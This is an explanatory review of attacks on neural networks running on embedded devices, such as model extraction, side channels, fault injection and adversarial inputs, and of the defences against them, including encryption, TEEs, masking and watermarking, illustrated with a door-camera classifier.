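# Security of deep learning on embedded devices: attacks on on-device models and the defences against them

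## On-device models and the people who can attack them

The security of deep learning on embedded devices is the study of how to attack and protect neural networks that run on hardware an attacker can hold, such as microcontrollers, phones, cameras, cars and small industrial computers. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the program does its task well. An on-device model is a trained network that runs on the user's own device instead of on a company's server. Makers like on-device models because they answer quickly and work without a connection, without sending recordings over the internet, but this means every unit sold contains a copy of the model.

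Some protections, such as encryption and trusted execution environments (TEEs), are meant to prevent an attack. A TEE is a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the main operating system cannot read or change. A watermark, a secret mark that the owner puts into the model to identify copies later, helps only after a theft. How useful either kind of protection is depends on what the attacker wants and how much access to the hardware they can get.

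Suppose a company sells a battery-powered door camera with an image classifier that sorts people into residents, couriers and strangers. The company paid for the training pictures and months of tuning, and it stores the trained weights as 8-bit numbers. It worries that a competitor might copy the classifier instead of training one, and that an intruder might reach the door unrecognised, without setting off an alert.

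### Layers, weights and 8-bit numbers

A network consists of layers, and a layer consists of many small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

A common choice for *f* replaces negative sums with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The results, called activations, are the input to the next layer. Image classifiers mostly use convolutional layers, which slide one small set of weights across the whole picture. The last layer produces a score for each category. The type, size and order of the layers make up the architecture. The architecture and weights together determine what the network computes, so anyone who obtains both has a complete copy of the model.

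During training, a computer repeatedly runs the network on labelled pictures, measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Inference is the use of the finished network on new input. Small devices mostly do inference only, because training still demands a lot of computing power (Joud, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021, *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models*). The training pictures stay with the company, though the weights can retain traces of them.

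Training normally uses 32-bit numbers with a decimal point. Quantisation replaces them with small integers to save memory and energy. *iRNN* (2021), a paper on quantising recurrent networks, gives the conversion in both directions, following the scheme of *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (2017). For 8 bits and values between $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$, the step size *S* and the zero point *Z* (the integer that represents zero) are

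$$S = \frac{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}{255}, \qquad Z = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{-x_{\min}}{S}\right)$$

and a number *x* becomes the integer *q*, which converts back to an approximate value *r*:

$$q = \mathrm{round}(x/S) + Z, \qquad r = S(q - Z)$$

Suppose the weights in one layer of the door camera's classifier lie between −0.5 and 0.775. Then *S* is 1.275/255 = 0.005 and *Z* is 100. A weight of 0.3172 divided by 0.005 gives 63.44, which rounds to 63. Adding *Z* gives 163, which the device stores. Converting back gives 0.005 × (163 − 100) = 0.315, which is 0.0022 less than the original weight. No weight in the layer can be off by more than half of *S*, or 0.0025. Many chips use signed integers from −128 to 127 instead. With the formula in *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020), the same weight becomes 35.

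This shrinks a classifier with five million weights from 20 MB to 5 MB. Quantisation doesn't hide the weights, because the device must also store *S* and *Z* to interpret the integers. If anything, it helps a thief slightly, because copying the rounded weights gives exactly the ones the camera uses, and someone who has to infer a weight from indirect evidence has only 256 values to try.

### From flash storage to the accelerator

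Lee, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Is Low Power Enough?*, built a battery-powered camera board with hardware similar enough to the door camera's to stand in for it. Its main chip is the STM32N6 from STMicroelectronics, a microcontroller (a cheap chip that combines a processor, some memory and control circuits). The chip also has an accelerator, circuitry that does little except run neural networks. The model on such a board passes through several places as the board computes an answer.

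The model starts as a file in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. Most microcontrollers have flash on the chip itself, but the STM32N6's manufacturing process does not support it. The chip's only permanent memory is 1.5 KB of fuses, according to STMicroelectronics' *Security with STM32N6*, so the model sits in a separate flash chip on the circuit board, where anyone who opens the case can connect to it. On-chip flash is harder to reach, but makers sometimes leave the debugging ports open. In *TinyML Security*, Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) cite work that extracted memory from products by Amazon, Google, LG, Samsung and Asus through such ports or by reading the flash directly. They consider this easy to prevent if the maker takes care. Many microcontrollers have a setting called read-out protection that blocks the ports. The remedy for external flash is encryption.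 Each STM32N6 has a unique 256-bit key that no software can read, and only the chip that encrypted a file with its key can decrypt that file.

The weights then have to get to the processor. STMicroelectronics' *How to use MCE for encryption/decryption on STM32 MCUs* describes three routes for code and data: use them straight from flash, copy them into external working memory, or copy them into memory on the chip. A cipher circuit can decrypt data from external memory as the processor reads it. The chip has 4.2 MB of internal memory, so a 5 MB classifier does not fit, and at least some of its weights must cross the circuit board each time the device classifies an image. *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues, 2019) describes the obvious attack of probing the memory bus during one inference to record the model. Encryption prevents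 this but does not hide the timing of the traffic, which can reveal the architecture because each layer fetches data at its own rate. To hide the timing, the device has to load weights ahead of time or make fake memory accesses.

The last stage is the accelerator. *Benchmarking Ultra-Low-Power µNPUs* (Millar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical design as a grid of small processing elements, each with its own multipliers and weight memory. STMicroelectronics' *How to start with Weights encryption using ST Neural-ART NPU* describes a compiler option for the STM32N6 that makes the accelerator fetch encrypted weights and decrypt them just before use. Readable weights then exist only inside the chip, but the power and electromagnetic radiation from the multiplications still vary with the numbers involved. Activations that overflow into external memory also need encrypting, because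 an attacker can use them to work out weights. The device must also output its result in some form, whether as a full list of scores or only by turning on a light.

This protection works only if the software switches it on correctly. STMicroelectronics' *STM32Cube software MCE driver encryption with zero value key in STM32N6* (2025) describes a driver fault that misconfigured the cipher circuit, so that someone with physical access might read external memory protected by that circuit alone. The fault affected version 1.2.0 and earlier of the chip's standard software package. PSA Certified's *STM32N65x Arm®‑based 32-bit MCU* (2025) shows that the chip had received a Level 3 certificate six months before the first version of that advisory. The certificate names the hardware and the built-in boot code, but the fault was in the driver.

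### What different chips can hold and protect

A device's memory largely determines where the model's weights are stored, and therefore how an attacker can reach them. The figures below come from Lee et al., Millar et al. and Huckelberry et al.

| Device | Kind | Working memory | Permanent storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAX78000 | Microcontroller with accelerator | 512 KB for data and 442 KB for weights in the accelerator, 128 KB for the processor | 512 KB |
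| Apollo4 Plus | Microcontroller without accelerator | 2.75 MB | 2 MB |
| STM32N6, on Lee and colleagues' board | Microcontroller with accelerator | 4.2 MB on the chip, 32 MB outside | 64 MB outside |
| Samsung Galaxy S24 | Phone | 8 GB | 512 GB |

An accelerator on a microcontroller is usually called a neural processing unit (NPU). There is a strong case for using one in a battery-powered device. In *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers*, Fanariotis, Orphanoudakis and Fotopoulos (2025) measured speed-ups of between 7 and more than 125 times for moderate to large networks on an Alif Ensemble E7. An NPU also encourages makers to use bigger models. The best image classifier that Lee and colleagues could fit on the Apollo4 Plus, with its weights in on-chip storage, correctly classified 62.0% of the images in the ImageNet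 benchmark. The best on the STM32N6, with its weights in external memory, reached 85.3%. The more accurate model therefore passes over exposed wires, where it can be read unless the maker encrypts it.

Protections on microcontrollers vary. Read-out protection is common, and so is secure boot, which starts only software that has the maker's digital signature. Many Arm processors have TrustZone, which separates a secure world from a non-secure one, but the smallest (the Cortex-M0 and M0+) do not. Huckelberry and colleagues point out that TrustZone does not encrypt memory, so a probe on the bus still picks up readable data.

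Phones have enough computing power for the protections used on laptops and servers, including full storage encryption and a TEE. Unlike door cameras, they also run third-party apps alongside the model. Edge GPUs, such as the modules in Nvidia's Jetson series, are small Linux computers with gigabytes of memory, usually in chips beside the processor, so they have the same weaknesses as any computer that an attacker can physically reach. An FPGA is a chip whose circuitry the device maker configures after the chip is manufactured. A designer can build decryption or other countermeasures directly into the circuit that runs the network, but most FPGAs load their configuration from external flash at start-up, so the configuration must be encrypted too.

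### An attacker who owns the hardware

A company that runs its model on a server sees every request. It can limit how many each customer makes, close an account, or change the model quickly. The door camera's maker can at most send a software update, which an attacker can avoid by keeping the camera offline. In *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) name theft of the entire model as the clearest case of a threat that on-device use makes easier, because someone with physical access to the device, or privileged access to its software, can copy the model from storage.

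Owners also have time, and they can buy more units. The most intrusive attacks often destroy the device, but this matters little if a replacement costs a hundred dollars. An attacker can also practise on a second unit. The threat model of Joud and colleagues explicitly allows measurements on a clone of the target, and Isakov and colleagues describe a timing attack that starts with buying the same hardware as the victim's to record how long different networks take to run on it. The STM32N6 can erase a battery-backed key when a sensor detects an intrusion, even with the main power off. This is a real obstacle, but an attacker willing to sacrifice a few cameras can find out where the sensors are.

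Per-device keys have a similar limitation. The key from one camera will not decrypt the flash of another, which helps protect the residents' recordings. But every camera of that model contains the same classifier, so a competitor needs to defeat the protection on only one.

Standard severity ratings fit this situation badly. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates security flaws from 0 to 10 and lowers the score when an attack requires physical access. Huckelberry and colleagues used it to rate reading out a device's memory and got 4.6, or "medium", even though they judged the attack simple and found that it needs no privileges and no help from the user. The lower score makes sense for a machine in a locked room, but a door camera hangs outside, and anyone can buy one.

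### Five levels of access and four goals

Isakov and colleagues sort attacks by how far the attacker gets into the device and by what they are after. Their levels of access, from least to most invasive, are these:

1. The interface. The attacker uses the device as anyone would, through its sensors or its network connection.
2. Software side channels. A side channel is unintended information that a computation gives off. Here the attacker picks it up without touching the device, for example by timing its replies, or from another program that shares the processor's cache.
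3. Physical side channels. The attacker comes close enough to measure power use or electromagnetic emission.
4. Circuit-board probing. The attacker attaches instruments to the wires and memory chips on the board, but does not enter any chip.
5. Opening the chip. The attacker removes the packaging and reads or disturbs the circuit itself, which takes a specialised laboratory.

An attacker may want to copthe model, learn private data, change outputs or stop the service, and each goal has its own classes of attack. Model extraction obtains a copy of the model, either its actual weights or a substitute that behaves like it. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was part of the training data, and model inversion reconstructs such records or their sensitive features. (Isakov and colleagues class the recovery of training data as an attack on the model, but it fits at least as well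 under private data.) An adversarial input is one deliberately altered to make the model give a wrong output. Fault injection deliberately causes a hardware error, such as a changed bit or a skipped instruction. Tampering replaces or edits the stored model, for instance to add a backdoor, a hidden trigger that produces an output the attacker chose. Resource exhaustion keeps the device so busy that it runs slowly or drains its battery.

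Crossing the levels with the goals gives the following grid, with examples mostly from Isakov and colleagues.

| Access | Copy the model | Learn private data | Change outputs | Stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Train a substitute on collected answers | Membership inference | Adversarial input | Trigger the device until the battery is flat |
| Software side channel | Infer the architecture from timing or cache use | No successful attack known in 2019 | Only indirectly, by helping to build a copy | Only indirectly, by showing which inputs take longest |
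| Physical side channel | Recover architecture and weights from power or emissions | Reconstruct the input picture from power use | Flip bits in memory by disturbing it from outside the chip | Crash the device with the same kind of fault |
| Board probing | Record the weights on the memory bus | Read recordings from memory | Overwrite memory | Flood the bus with fake accesses |
| Opening the chip | Read weights after decryption (plausible, no example in 2019) | Read user data after decryption (likewise) | Flip bits with a laser | Destroy the chip |

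Faults don't quite fit in the third row, because a side channel only reads information and a fault changes something, but the survey discusses the two together. The survey also describes software side channels as less useful on edge devices than in the cloud, because most edge devices serve a single user. This reasoning applies better to the door camera than to a phone.

Their treatment of the last column needs a correction for battery-powered devices, because an attacker can drain the battery by making the device process more pictures. They held that attacks on availability work only against networks whose running time depends on the input, since an ordinary network takes the same time on every picture. Lee and colleagues projected that four AA cells would power their STM32N6 camera for 381 days at 100 captures a day. Their formula gives about 45 days at 1,000 captures a day, a rate an attacker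 could cause by repeatedly setting off a motion sensor.

An attacker's access to the hardware is separate from their knowledge of the model. An attacker with white-box access knows the architecture and the weights, while one with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs. Joud and colleagues stress that a successful extraction gives a black-box attacker something close to white-box access, which makes adversarial inputs much easier to find. Attacks prepared on a copy of the model also tend to work on the original.

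This matters for the door camera because its two adversaries need different things from a copy. The competitor wants one that classifies visitors well, even if it corrects a few of the original's errors, while the intruder needs one that makes the same errors as the original. The intruder can buy a camera of the same model, study it at home for as long as they like, and then need only the first level of access at the victim's door, which is to walk up and be seen.

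## The case for preventing theft and tampering

The simplest defence against an attacker who takes a camera home to study is to make sure they can't extract anything useful from it. Some researchers want to keep the model secret, mainly by encrypting it and letting only trusted software access it. Others, who come from hardware security, want manufacturers to build neural networks the way they build cryptographic chips, such as those in bank cards, so that even someone probing the running circuit learns nothing.

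### The argument for secrecy

Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) write in *VECODI* that training a model takes a lot of computing power and "significant effort in collecting and curating training data", so companies treat the result as property. Under the paper's strict target, an attacker who controls the device should learn nothing about the model beyond what its provider allows.

A company can cancel a leaked cryptographic key and issue a new one, but a stolen model is harder to replace. Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues (2021), in *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks*, point out that cryptographic products usually have a way to refresh their keys, while neural networks keep the same weights. They are concerned that this lets an attacker collect far more measurements of the same secret, but the difference also matters after a theft. The door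 camera's maker could train a new classifier, at further expense, but the competitor's copy of the old one would still recognise couriers as well as before.

A stolen model can also help a thief carry out further attacks. Aydin Aysu of North Carolina State University, who works on both attacks and defences, says in NC State's *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models* that a leaked model "becomes more vulnerable to attacks – because third parties can study the model". Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a 2024 study that converted models from phone apps back into a form that supports white-box attacks. Adversarial inputs then succeeded 89.03% of the time, against 10.23% for black-box attacks. The gap isn't always so wide. In another study they cite, attacks on ten real apps had an average success rate of 66.6% using substitute models trained on the apps' inputs and outputs,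 without extracting the original models.

A watermark can help the owner only after the model has been stolen. The owner has to find the copy, show that it contains the mark, and then persuade a court or a customer to act, while a competitor keeps selling cameras that run the copy. A watermark does not help against an intruder who copies a classifier to practise fooling it, because the intruder never has to show the copy to anyone.

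Kiri and colleagues extend the argument from theft to tampering. Malware on the camera could report that every stranger is a courier. Their device therefore attaches to each result a proof that the expected code ran the expected model on data from the real sensor. This is a form of attestation, which uses a secret in the device to check that the right software or model is running. It would not expose an adversarial input, because the right model does process a real picture but misclassifies it.

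All this depends on TrustZone. The attacker may control all the other software and copy the flash, but the code in the secure world must be free of vulnerabilities. Kiri and colleagues also concede that the model's answers reveal information about it, so they let the provider choose a limit on how many inferences a customer can run. That limit is hard to set for a door camera. At 100 captures a day, it has to allow 36,500 inferences to avoid locking the residents out within a year. A thief can use the same number, or buy ten cameras and get ten times as many.

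High training costs are also a weaker reason to protect small models than the literature suggests. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on neural-network hardware, Potluri and Koushanfar give the example of GPT-4, which they say cost over $100 million to train. Dubey and colleagues cite an estimate of $4.6 million for a recent model, but the network they protect reads handwritten digits. Neither figure is a good guide to the cost of a door camera's classifier. Most of the classifier's value is probably in the labelled pictures used to train it, so secrecy matters most to companies whose pictures would be hard for a competitor to collect.

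### The argument for hardened hardware

Kiri and colleagues exclude side channels, fault injection and invasive changes to the hardware, which they think need separate countermeasures. This is normal in work on TrustZone, but the hardware researchers disagree with it. A TEE controls which software can read the weights, but it doesn't hide the current that the chip draws while multiplying them, so an attacker who measures that current with a probe can bypass the TEE.

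In differential power analysis, an attacker records a chip's power use over many runs and looks for statistical links between those measurements and guesses about a secret value inside the chip. Dubey and colleagues assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker owns the device, chooses its inputs, sees its outputs and knows the circuit down to each logic gate. Only the weights are secret, and they take the place of the cryptographic key. The team's main defence is masking, which splits each secret value into random shares so that no single measured value depends on the secret.

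An attacker who sees only a model's outputs has to infer the weights from them, and the mathematical methods in Potluri and Koushanfar's survey usually handle no more than two or three layers. An attacker with a probe can measure what happens between the layers. This makes hardware attacks, in their words, "many orders of magnitude more powerful", both in the number of queries they need and in the accuracy of the copy.

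According to NC State, Aysu's group placed an electromagnetic probe on Google's Edge TPU, a commercial accelerator, and recovered the details of each layer of the model, such as its type and size, with 99.91% accuracy. They needed a second, identical chip for comparison but did not have to hack into the device. The signal revealed the model's architecture, but recovering its exact weights is a separate task.

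Cryptography also supplies a test. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *No TPU Left Behind*, apply a method called Test Vector Leakage Assessment to the same kind of chip. The tester runs the network many times on one fixed input and many times on random inputs, records the chip's power use or emissions, and compares the two sets of recordings:

$$t = \frac{\mu_f-\mu_r}{\sqrt{\sigma_f^2/N_f+\sigma_r^2/N_r}}$$

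Here μ is the average signal, σ² its variance and *N* the number of recordings, with *f* for the fixed set and *r* for the random one. If the absolute value of *t* exceeds 4.5, the tester concludes that the chip leaks.

The outcome depends heavily on *N*. Suppose the signal averages 10.2 units for the fixed input and 10.0 for the random ones, with a standard deviation of 5 in both sets. With 1,000 recordings in each set, *t* is 0.2/√(0.025 + 0.025), or about 0.9, and the chip passes. With 100,000 in each, *t* is about 8.9 and the same chip fails. A claim that a chip doesn't leak therefore means little without the number of measurements. One version of Dubey and colleagues' masked circuit that uses fewer resources showed a significant leak only after 270,000 measurements. A failed test shows only that the signal depends on the input, and an attacker would still have a lot of work to do to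 recover the weights from it.

Cryptographic chips also have to withstand faults. CEA-Leti's *Evaluating the robustness of embedded neural network models* describes how researchers at the French institute used a laser to cause faults in Cortex-M microcontrollers, a family of small Arm processors. An attacker can learn a model's weights by comparing its outputs with and without such faults. The institute wants standard tests of this kind as a step towards certifying embedded AI. *Physical and Intrinsic Security of Embedded Neural Networks*, the page of the publicly funded French project PICTURE, also argues that any assessment should include physical attacks.

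As Joud and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison with cryptography fails in one important respect. Cryptographers design ciphers to resist mathematical attack, so only the circuit still needs protection, but neural networks have no such resistance. Even on a chip that leaked nothing, a classifier would still answer queries, and an adversarial input could still fool it.

Hardening also adds substantial overhead. Masking multiplied the area-delay product (size times running time) of Dubey and colleagues' circuit by 4.7 to 5.4, depending on the type of adder. Kurian and colleagues add that masking and similar methods need changes to the hardware or the compiler, so owners of an Edge TPU can't use them. Their own method, which trains several versions of each layer and picks among them at random, works on existing chips but leaves some layers above the 4.5 threshold.

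Both papers exclude fault attacks, so neither offers all the protection that the comparison with a bank card implies. Dubey and colleagues also assume that the model is stored in protected memory and that nobody is eavesdropping on the memory bus. A device maker who followed only their advice could lose the model to someone who copied the flash memory, and one who followed only Kiri and colleagues could lose it to someone with a probe.

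Some researchers doubt that weights are as exposed as keys. A typical key has 128 or 256 bits, while the door camera's classifier has five million weights. *MGX* (2020), a memory-protection design for accelerators, leaves out power and electromagnetic attacks because its designers believe that recovering weights should be "far more difficult". *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) also objects to the comparison.

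Some people who carry out these attacks also have doubts about them. *A Practical Introduction to Side-Channel Extraction of Deep Neural Network Parameters* reports several challenges in recovering exact weights from software on a Cortex-M7, a high-end microcontroller. *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that researchers have questioned whether the approach is practical against complex, real-world networks. Potluri and Koushanfar found that 64% of the published attacks and defences concerned hardware that performs one operation at a time, although products mostly use accelerators that perform many at once. The alarming results may therefore not apply to the chips people buy.

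### Where the research effort has gone

Most published defences follow the argument for secrecy, according to a systematic review that Tsiatsikas and colleagues released in May 2026. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for work from 2019 to 2025 and found 260 different papers. After removing those that failed their criteria, they had 17 papers on attacks and 44 on defences. (The review's introduction gives a total of 71, but the counts in its method section add up to 61.) They sorted the papers as follows.

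| Category | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs | 6 | 0 |
| Intellectual property | 4 | 27 |
| Physical attacks | 2 | 3 |
| Data privacy | 2 | 10 |
| Integrity | 2 | 3 |
| Availability | 1 | 0 |

Of the 44 defences, 27 protect intellectual property and none deals with the most studied kind of attack. Tsiatsikas and colleagues call this a critical gap. The defence column adds up to 43, one short of the stated total.

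Part of the gap probably comes from the search terms. Both queries required the title, abstract or keywords to contain "on-device inference", "edge inference", "on-device model", "mobile AI" or "TinyML". Hardware researchers often write about "edge devices", "embedded" networks or "accelerators" instead. The 44 don't include Dubey and colleagues' masking paper, which describes a defence for edge hardware and appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in 2021.

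The remaining search terms skewed the result further. Neither query included "fault injection", but this probably excluded few attack papers, because the attack query included the plain word "attack". The defence query included "defense" and "defence", but nearly all its more specific terms concerned secrecy or privacy, such as "TEE", "obfuscation" and "model protection". It left out "robustness", "adversarial training", "masking" and "watermark". Because the two queries used different terms, the two columns of the table aren't strictly comparable.

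Defences against adversarial inputs on small devices do exist. *Stochastic-Shield* (Qendro, de Jong and Maji, 2021) proposes one that filters the input and adds randomness to a quantised network. Its title and abstract contain none of the five required phrases, although the abstract refers to "tiny hardware platforms". *David and Goliath* (2024) tests how defences designed for full-precision networks perform on quantised ones for microcontrollers. Neither paper is in the review.

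One paper in the review may be an exception. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe the FakeNN system as a defence against both theft and adversarial attacks, but their table lists it only under theft. They also count a 2021 study of poorly protected models in phone apps as a defence, so their count of 44 is approximate.

A more cautious reading is that research describing itself as on-device or TinyML focuses mostly on secrecy. Supporters of secrecy could also object to the zero in the first row, because if hiding the weights makes adversarial inputs harder to find, the 27 papers on intellectual property are partly about adversarial inputs.

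### What the two arguments depend on

The argument for secrecy holds only if encryption and TEEs keep other software away from the model, even on small chips, where designers often have room to shield only part of it. It also assumes that a thief needs the weights, but encrypting the flash won't stop the competitor if they can train a good enough classifier from the camera's outputs. It is unclear how much a stolen copy would help the intruder compared with attacking without one, since black-box success rates were 10% in one study and 67% in another.

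The case for hardened hardware depends on whether a probe can recover the weights of a full-size network from a parallel accelerator, or only those of small networks on simpler chips. If it can recover only the small ones, a maker would be using about five times the chip area and running time to stop an attack that doesn't work on its product. The case for fault protection depends on whether an attacker can use a fault to choose the camera's answer, so that it identifies a stranger as a resident, or can only cause random wrong answers.

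## The case for assuming the model will be exposed

Encryption, TEEs and masking protect the door camera's classifier only until someone extracts its weights, which some researchers assume will happen sooner or later. Those who study adversarial inputs conclude that a maker should train and test its model against an attacker who already has the weights. Those who work on watermarks conclude that a maker who can't prevent copying should at least be able to prove that it happened, so that courts, business partners and app stores can act.

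### One extraction serves every later copy

Both conclusions draw on an economic argument that is older than on-device models. In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a study of music, films and software written at Microsoft in the early 2000s, Biddle, England and colleagues assumed that some users will always manage to copy anything sold to a mass market, and that everyone else can then use the copy without repeating the work. The code that broke DVD encryption, for example, spread through websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts.

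The maker's protection has to hold on every camera sold, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. If *n* people each have an independent chance *p* of extracting the classifier, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If 2,000 people try to extract the model and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance, the probability *P* that at least one succeeds is about 86%, even though the protection stops any given attacker 99.9% of the time. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because attackers share methods and a chip with no usable flaw defeats all of them.

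The costs also favour the attacker. A competitor who pays a laboratory $50,000 for the weights and puts them in 10,000 cameras adds $5 to the cost of each. If the maker spends an extra dollar per unit on protection, it pays that for every unit, including those that nobody attacks.

Biddle and colleagues restricted their argument to goods that thousands or millions of people want, and left out industrial secrets, but hardly anyone wants a door camera's classifier. With five serious attempts instead of 2,000, *P* falls to 0.5%. However, a competitor doesn't need a file-sharing network, only one successful extraction for its own use. Prevention can also be worth paying for even if it only delays extraction. Biddle and colleagues report that copy protection typically lasted months to years, though mostly on content that few people wanted. That may be long enough for a maker that replaces its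 classifier every year.

### Kerckhoffs's principle applied to weights

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The second, as translated in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, is that the system must not need secrecy and may "without inconvenience fall into enemy hands". Armies lose equipment, so the only secret should be a key that they can change. A camera maker also loses control of its equipment, because it hands over a device with every sale.

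*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies this principle to neural networks. It assumes that the attacker knows exactly how a defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, but the secret should be easy to replace after a leak, and querying the system should reveal nothing about it. Unlike a cryptographic key, the door camera's weights meet neither condition.

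Part of a model may already be public, because many developers adapt a published model instead of training one from scratch. *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploited the similarity between adapted and published models and succeeded against 38 of 53 Android apps.

Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't strictly require a tester to give the attacker the weights. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, sets a minimum for any convincing test, which is that the attacker knows the architecture and training algorithm and can query the model, but doesn't necessarily have the weights. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) likewise treats an attacker who knows the training process but not the exact weights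 as consistent with the principle. The case for giving the attacker an on-device model's weights therefore needs a second premise, that buyers can get at them. A company can reasonably dispute that premise if it keeps its classifier on a server, but less easily if it sells door cameras that run the classifier.

### What a hidden weight leaves unchanged

Carlini and colleagues give a definition of robustness that shows why they distrust secrecy:

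$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\right]$$

*x* is a picture, *y* is its correct label, and *x′* is an altered version that differs from *x* by no more than ε on some measure *D*. *f* is the network, and *L* is the size of its error. The formula takes the worst error that a permitted alteration can cause and averages it over all pictures. This average doesn't depend on what the attacker knows. Hiding the weights makes the worst *x′* harder to find but doesn't remove it, and a later leak or a better search can reveal it.

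Testers can rarely compute the maximum exactly, so they estimate it with the strongest attack they can build, which usually means giving themselves access to the weights. Ordinary testing is a poor substitute because it can easily miss rare failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A model that withstands white-box attacks also withstands black-box ones, but a good result against a black-box attacker is little evidence of white-box security.

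This strictness comes from experience. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) attacked two published defences for ImageNet classifiers, with full access to the models and changing each pixel by at most 4 of its 255 brightness steps. Accuracy fell to 0% for both. The designers of one defence had claimed white-box security only against attackers who didn't know the defence was there.

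*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examines nine defences from another 2018 conference. Attackers usually follow the gradient, a calculation that shows how to change each pixel to increase the network's error fastest. Seven of the nine relied on making the gradient useless or misleading. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner approximated it, or averaged it over the defence's random choices, and cut accuracy to below 10% for six of the seven and to 55% for the other. Hidden weights also deny the attacker a gradient without changing how the network responds to any picture.

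None of these tests involved an embedded device, and their results suggest that white-box robustness is hard to achieve. The best result on small colour photographs came from a network trained on adversarial inputs, which still classified only 47% of the altered pictures correctly. Following this advice in 2018 would have given a maker a realistic measure of a classifier's robustness without making the classifier reliable under attack.

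### Objections to the white-box test

*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) questions when a white-box attacker is realistic and criticises papers for assuming one without giving a reason. It treats full knowledge of the model as a sign of an insider, whom a company should catch by other means. That argument is fair for a model on a server, but the door camera's attacker is a customer who has the device.

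Huang, Zheng and colleagues raise a more practical objection. An attacker who extracts the model from a phone app still has to get an altered picture into another person's phone, and the owner normally decides what to photograph. The researchers list this as an open problem for attackers. This obstacle makes white-box robustness less urgent for many apps, but not for a camera that photographs whoever comes to the door, because an intruder controls much of the input, including their clothing and anything they carry.

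A secret key offers a compromise between hidden and exposed weights. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) proposes a detector that looks for suspicious activations, using a rule selected by the key. A vendor could use different keys for different products, so that adversarial inputs developed on one would fail on another. If every door camera had its own key, practising on a purchased unit would help an intruder less. The key is small and replaceable, as Carlini and colleagues require, but attackers can try to work out the rule by sending test inputs, and the maker would have to show that this doesn't work.

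### Making a copy provable

Watermark researchers are usually just as pessimistic about keeping models secret. *Reliable Model Watermarking* (2024) calls preventing theft at source "exceedingly difficult". *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025) concludes that finding copied models and taking legal action against the copiers is more practical than trying to stop all theft. Huang, Zheng and colleagues extend the traditional security aims of confidentiality, integrity and availability with accountability after release, which they define as the owner's ability to verify ownership of a model after a suspected theft.

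*THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the app store responsible for marking models, because most developers lack the expertise or don't know that they should. Its tool extracts the model from a submitted app, adds a mark and rebuilds the app. The store keeps a database of secret test inputs with the answers that a marked model should give, so it can query suspicious apps automatically, even if a thief has encrypted the stolen model. The tool succeeded on 327 of 403 Android apps from Google Play (81%). It has to extract each model first, with techniques that a thief could also use, so this result is good evidence that phone models are exposed, though it doesn't show how often a mark would identify a thief.

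The door camera's maker has no app store to do this work. It could write a ban on copying into contracts with its suppliers, ask shops to remove a rival product, or sue. All of these depend on deterrence. A thief who weighs the odds will hold back if

$$qF > G$$

where *G* is the gain from the theft, *F* the penalty and *q* the chance of having to pay it. Suppose the owner has a 50% chance of finding the copy, the mark then has an 80% chance of having survived in it, and a court or shop then has a 30% chance of acting. Multiplied together, these make *q* 12%. A theft worth $200,000 would then pay off unless the penalty exceeded about $1.7 million.

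### Thieves whom deterrence doesn't reach

If any of those chances is close to zero, so is *q*. An owner can't collect a penalty from an anonymous seller who changes brand names every few months, and a foreign court may not take up the case. Private users such as the intruder are just as hard to pursue. Biddle and colleagues thought it hard to imagine how anyone could observe and prosecute encrypted sharing among friends.

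They did see some promise in marking each buyer's copy differently, so that a leak can be traced to its source. The owner wouldn't need to put any detection keys on customers' devices. But individual copies cost more to distribute, and someone can damage the marks by combining several copies. Detection is also statistical, so an accused buyer can dispute the result. If a door camera was bought with cash, its mark might identify only the shop that sold it.

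Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning*, criticise watermarking because it can't prevent unauthorised use and because thieves may remove or forge the mark. *Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024) overstates the problem by claiming that all protection becomes meaningless once a model is stolen, since watermarks are meant for use after a theft. Both works favour models that function properly only with a key. However, Song and colleagues assume that authorised users won't share their keys, and a thief who buys a door camera has no reason to keep its key private.

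Deterrence works best against an established competitor, which has a registered address and has to sell its cameras in public. Such a competitor is also the thief who can do the maker the most commercial harm, so the argument for proof still holds despite the objection. However, it applies to only one of the door camera's two adversaries.

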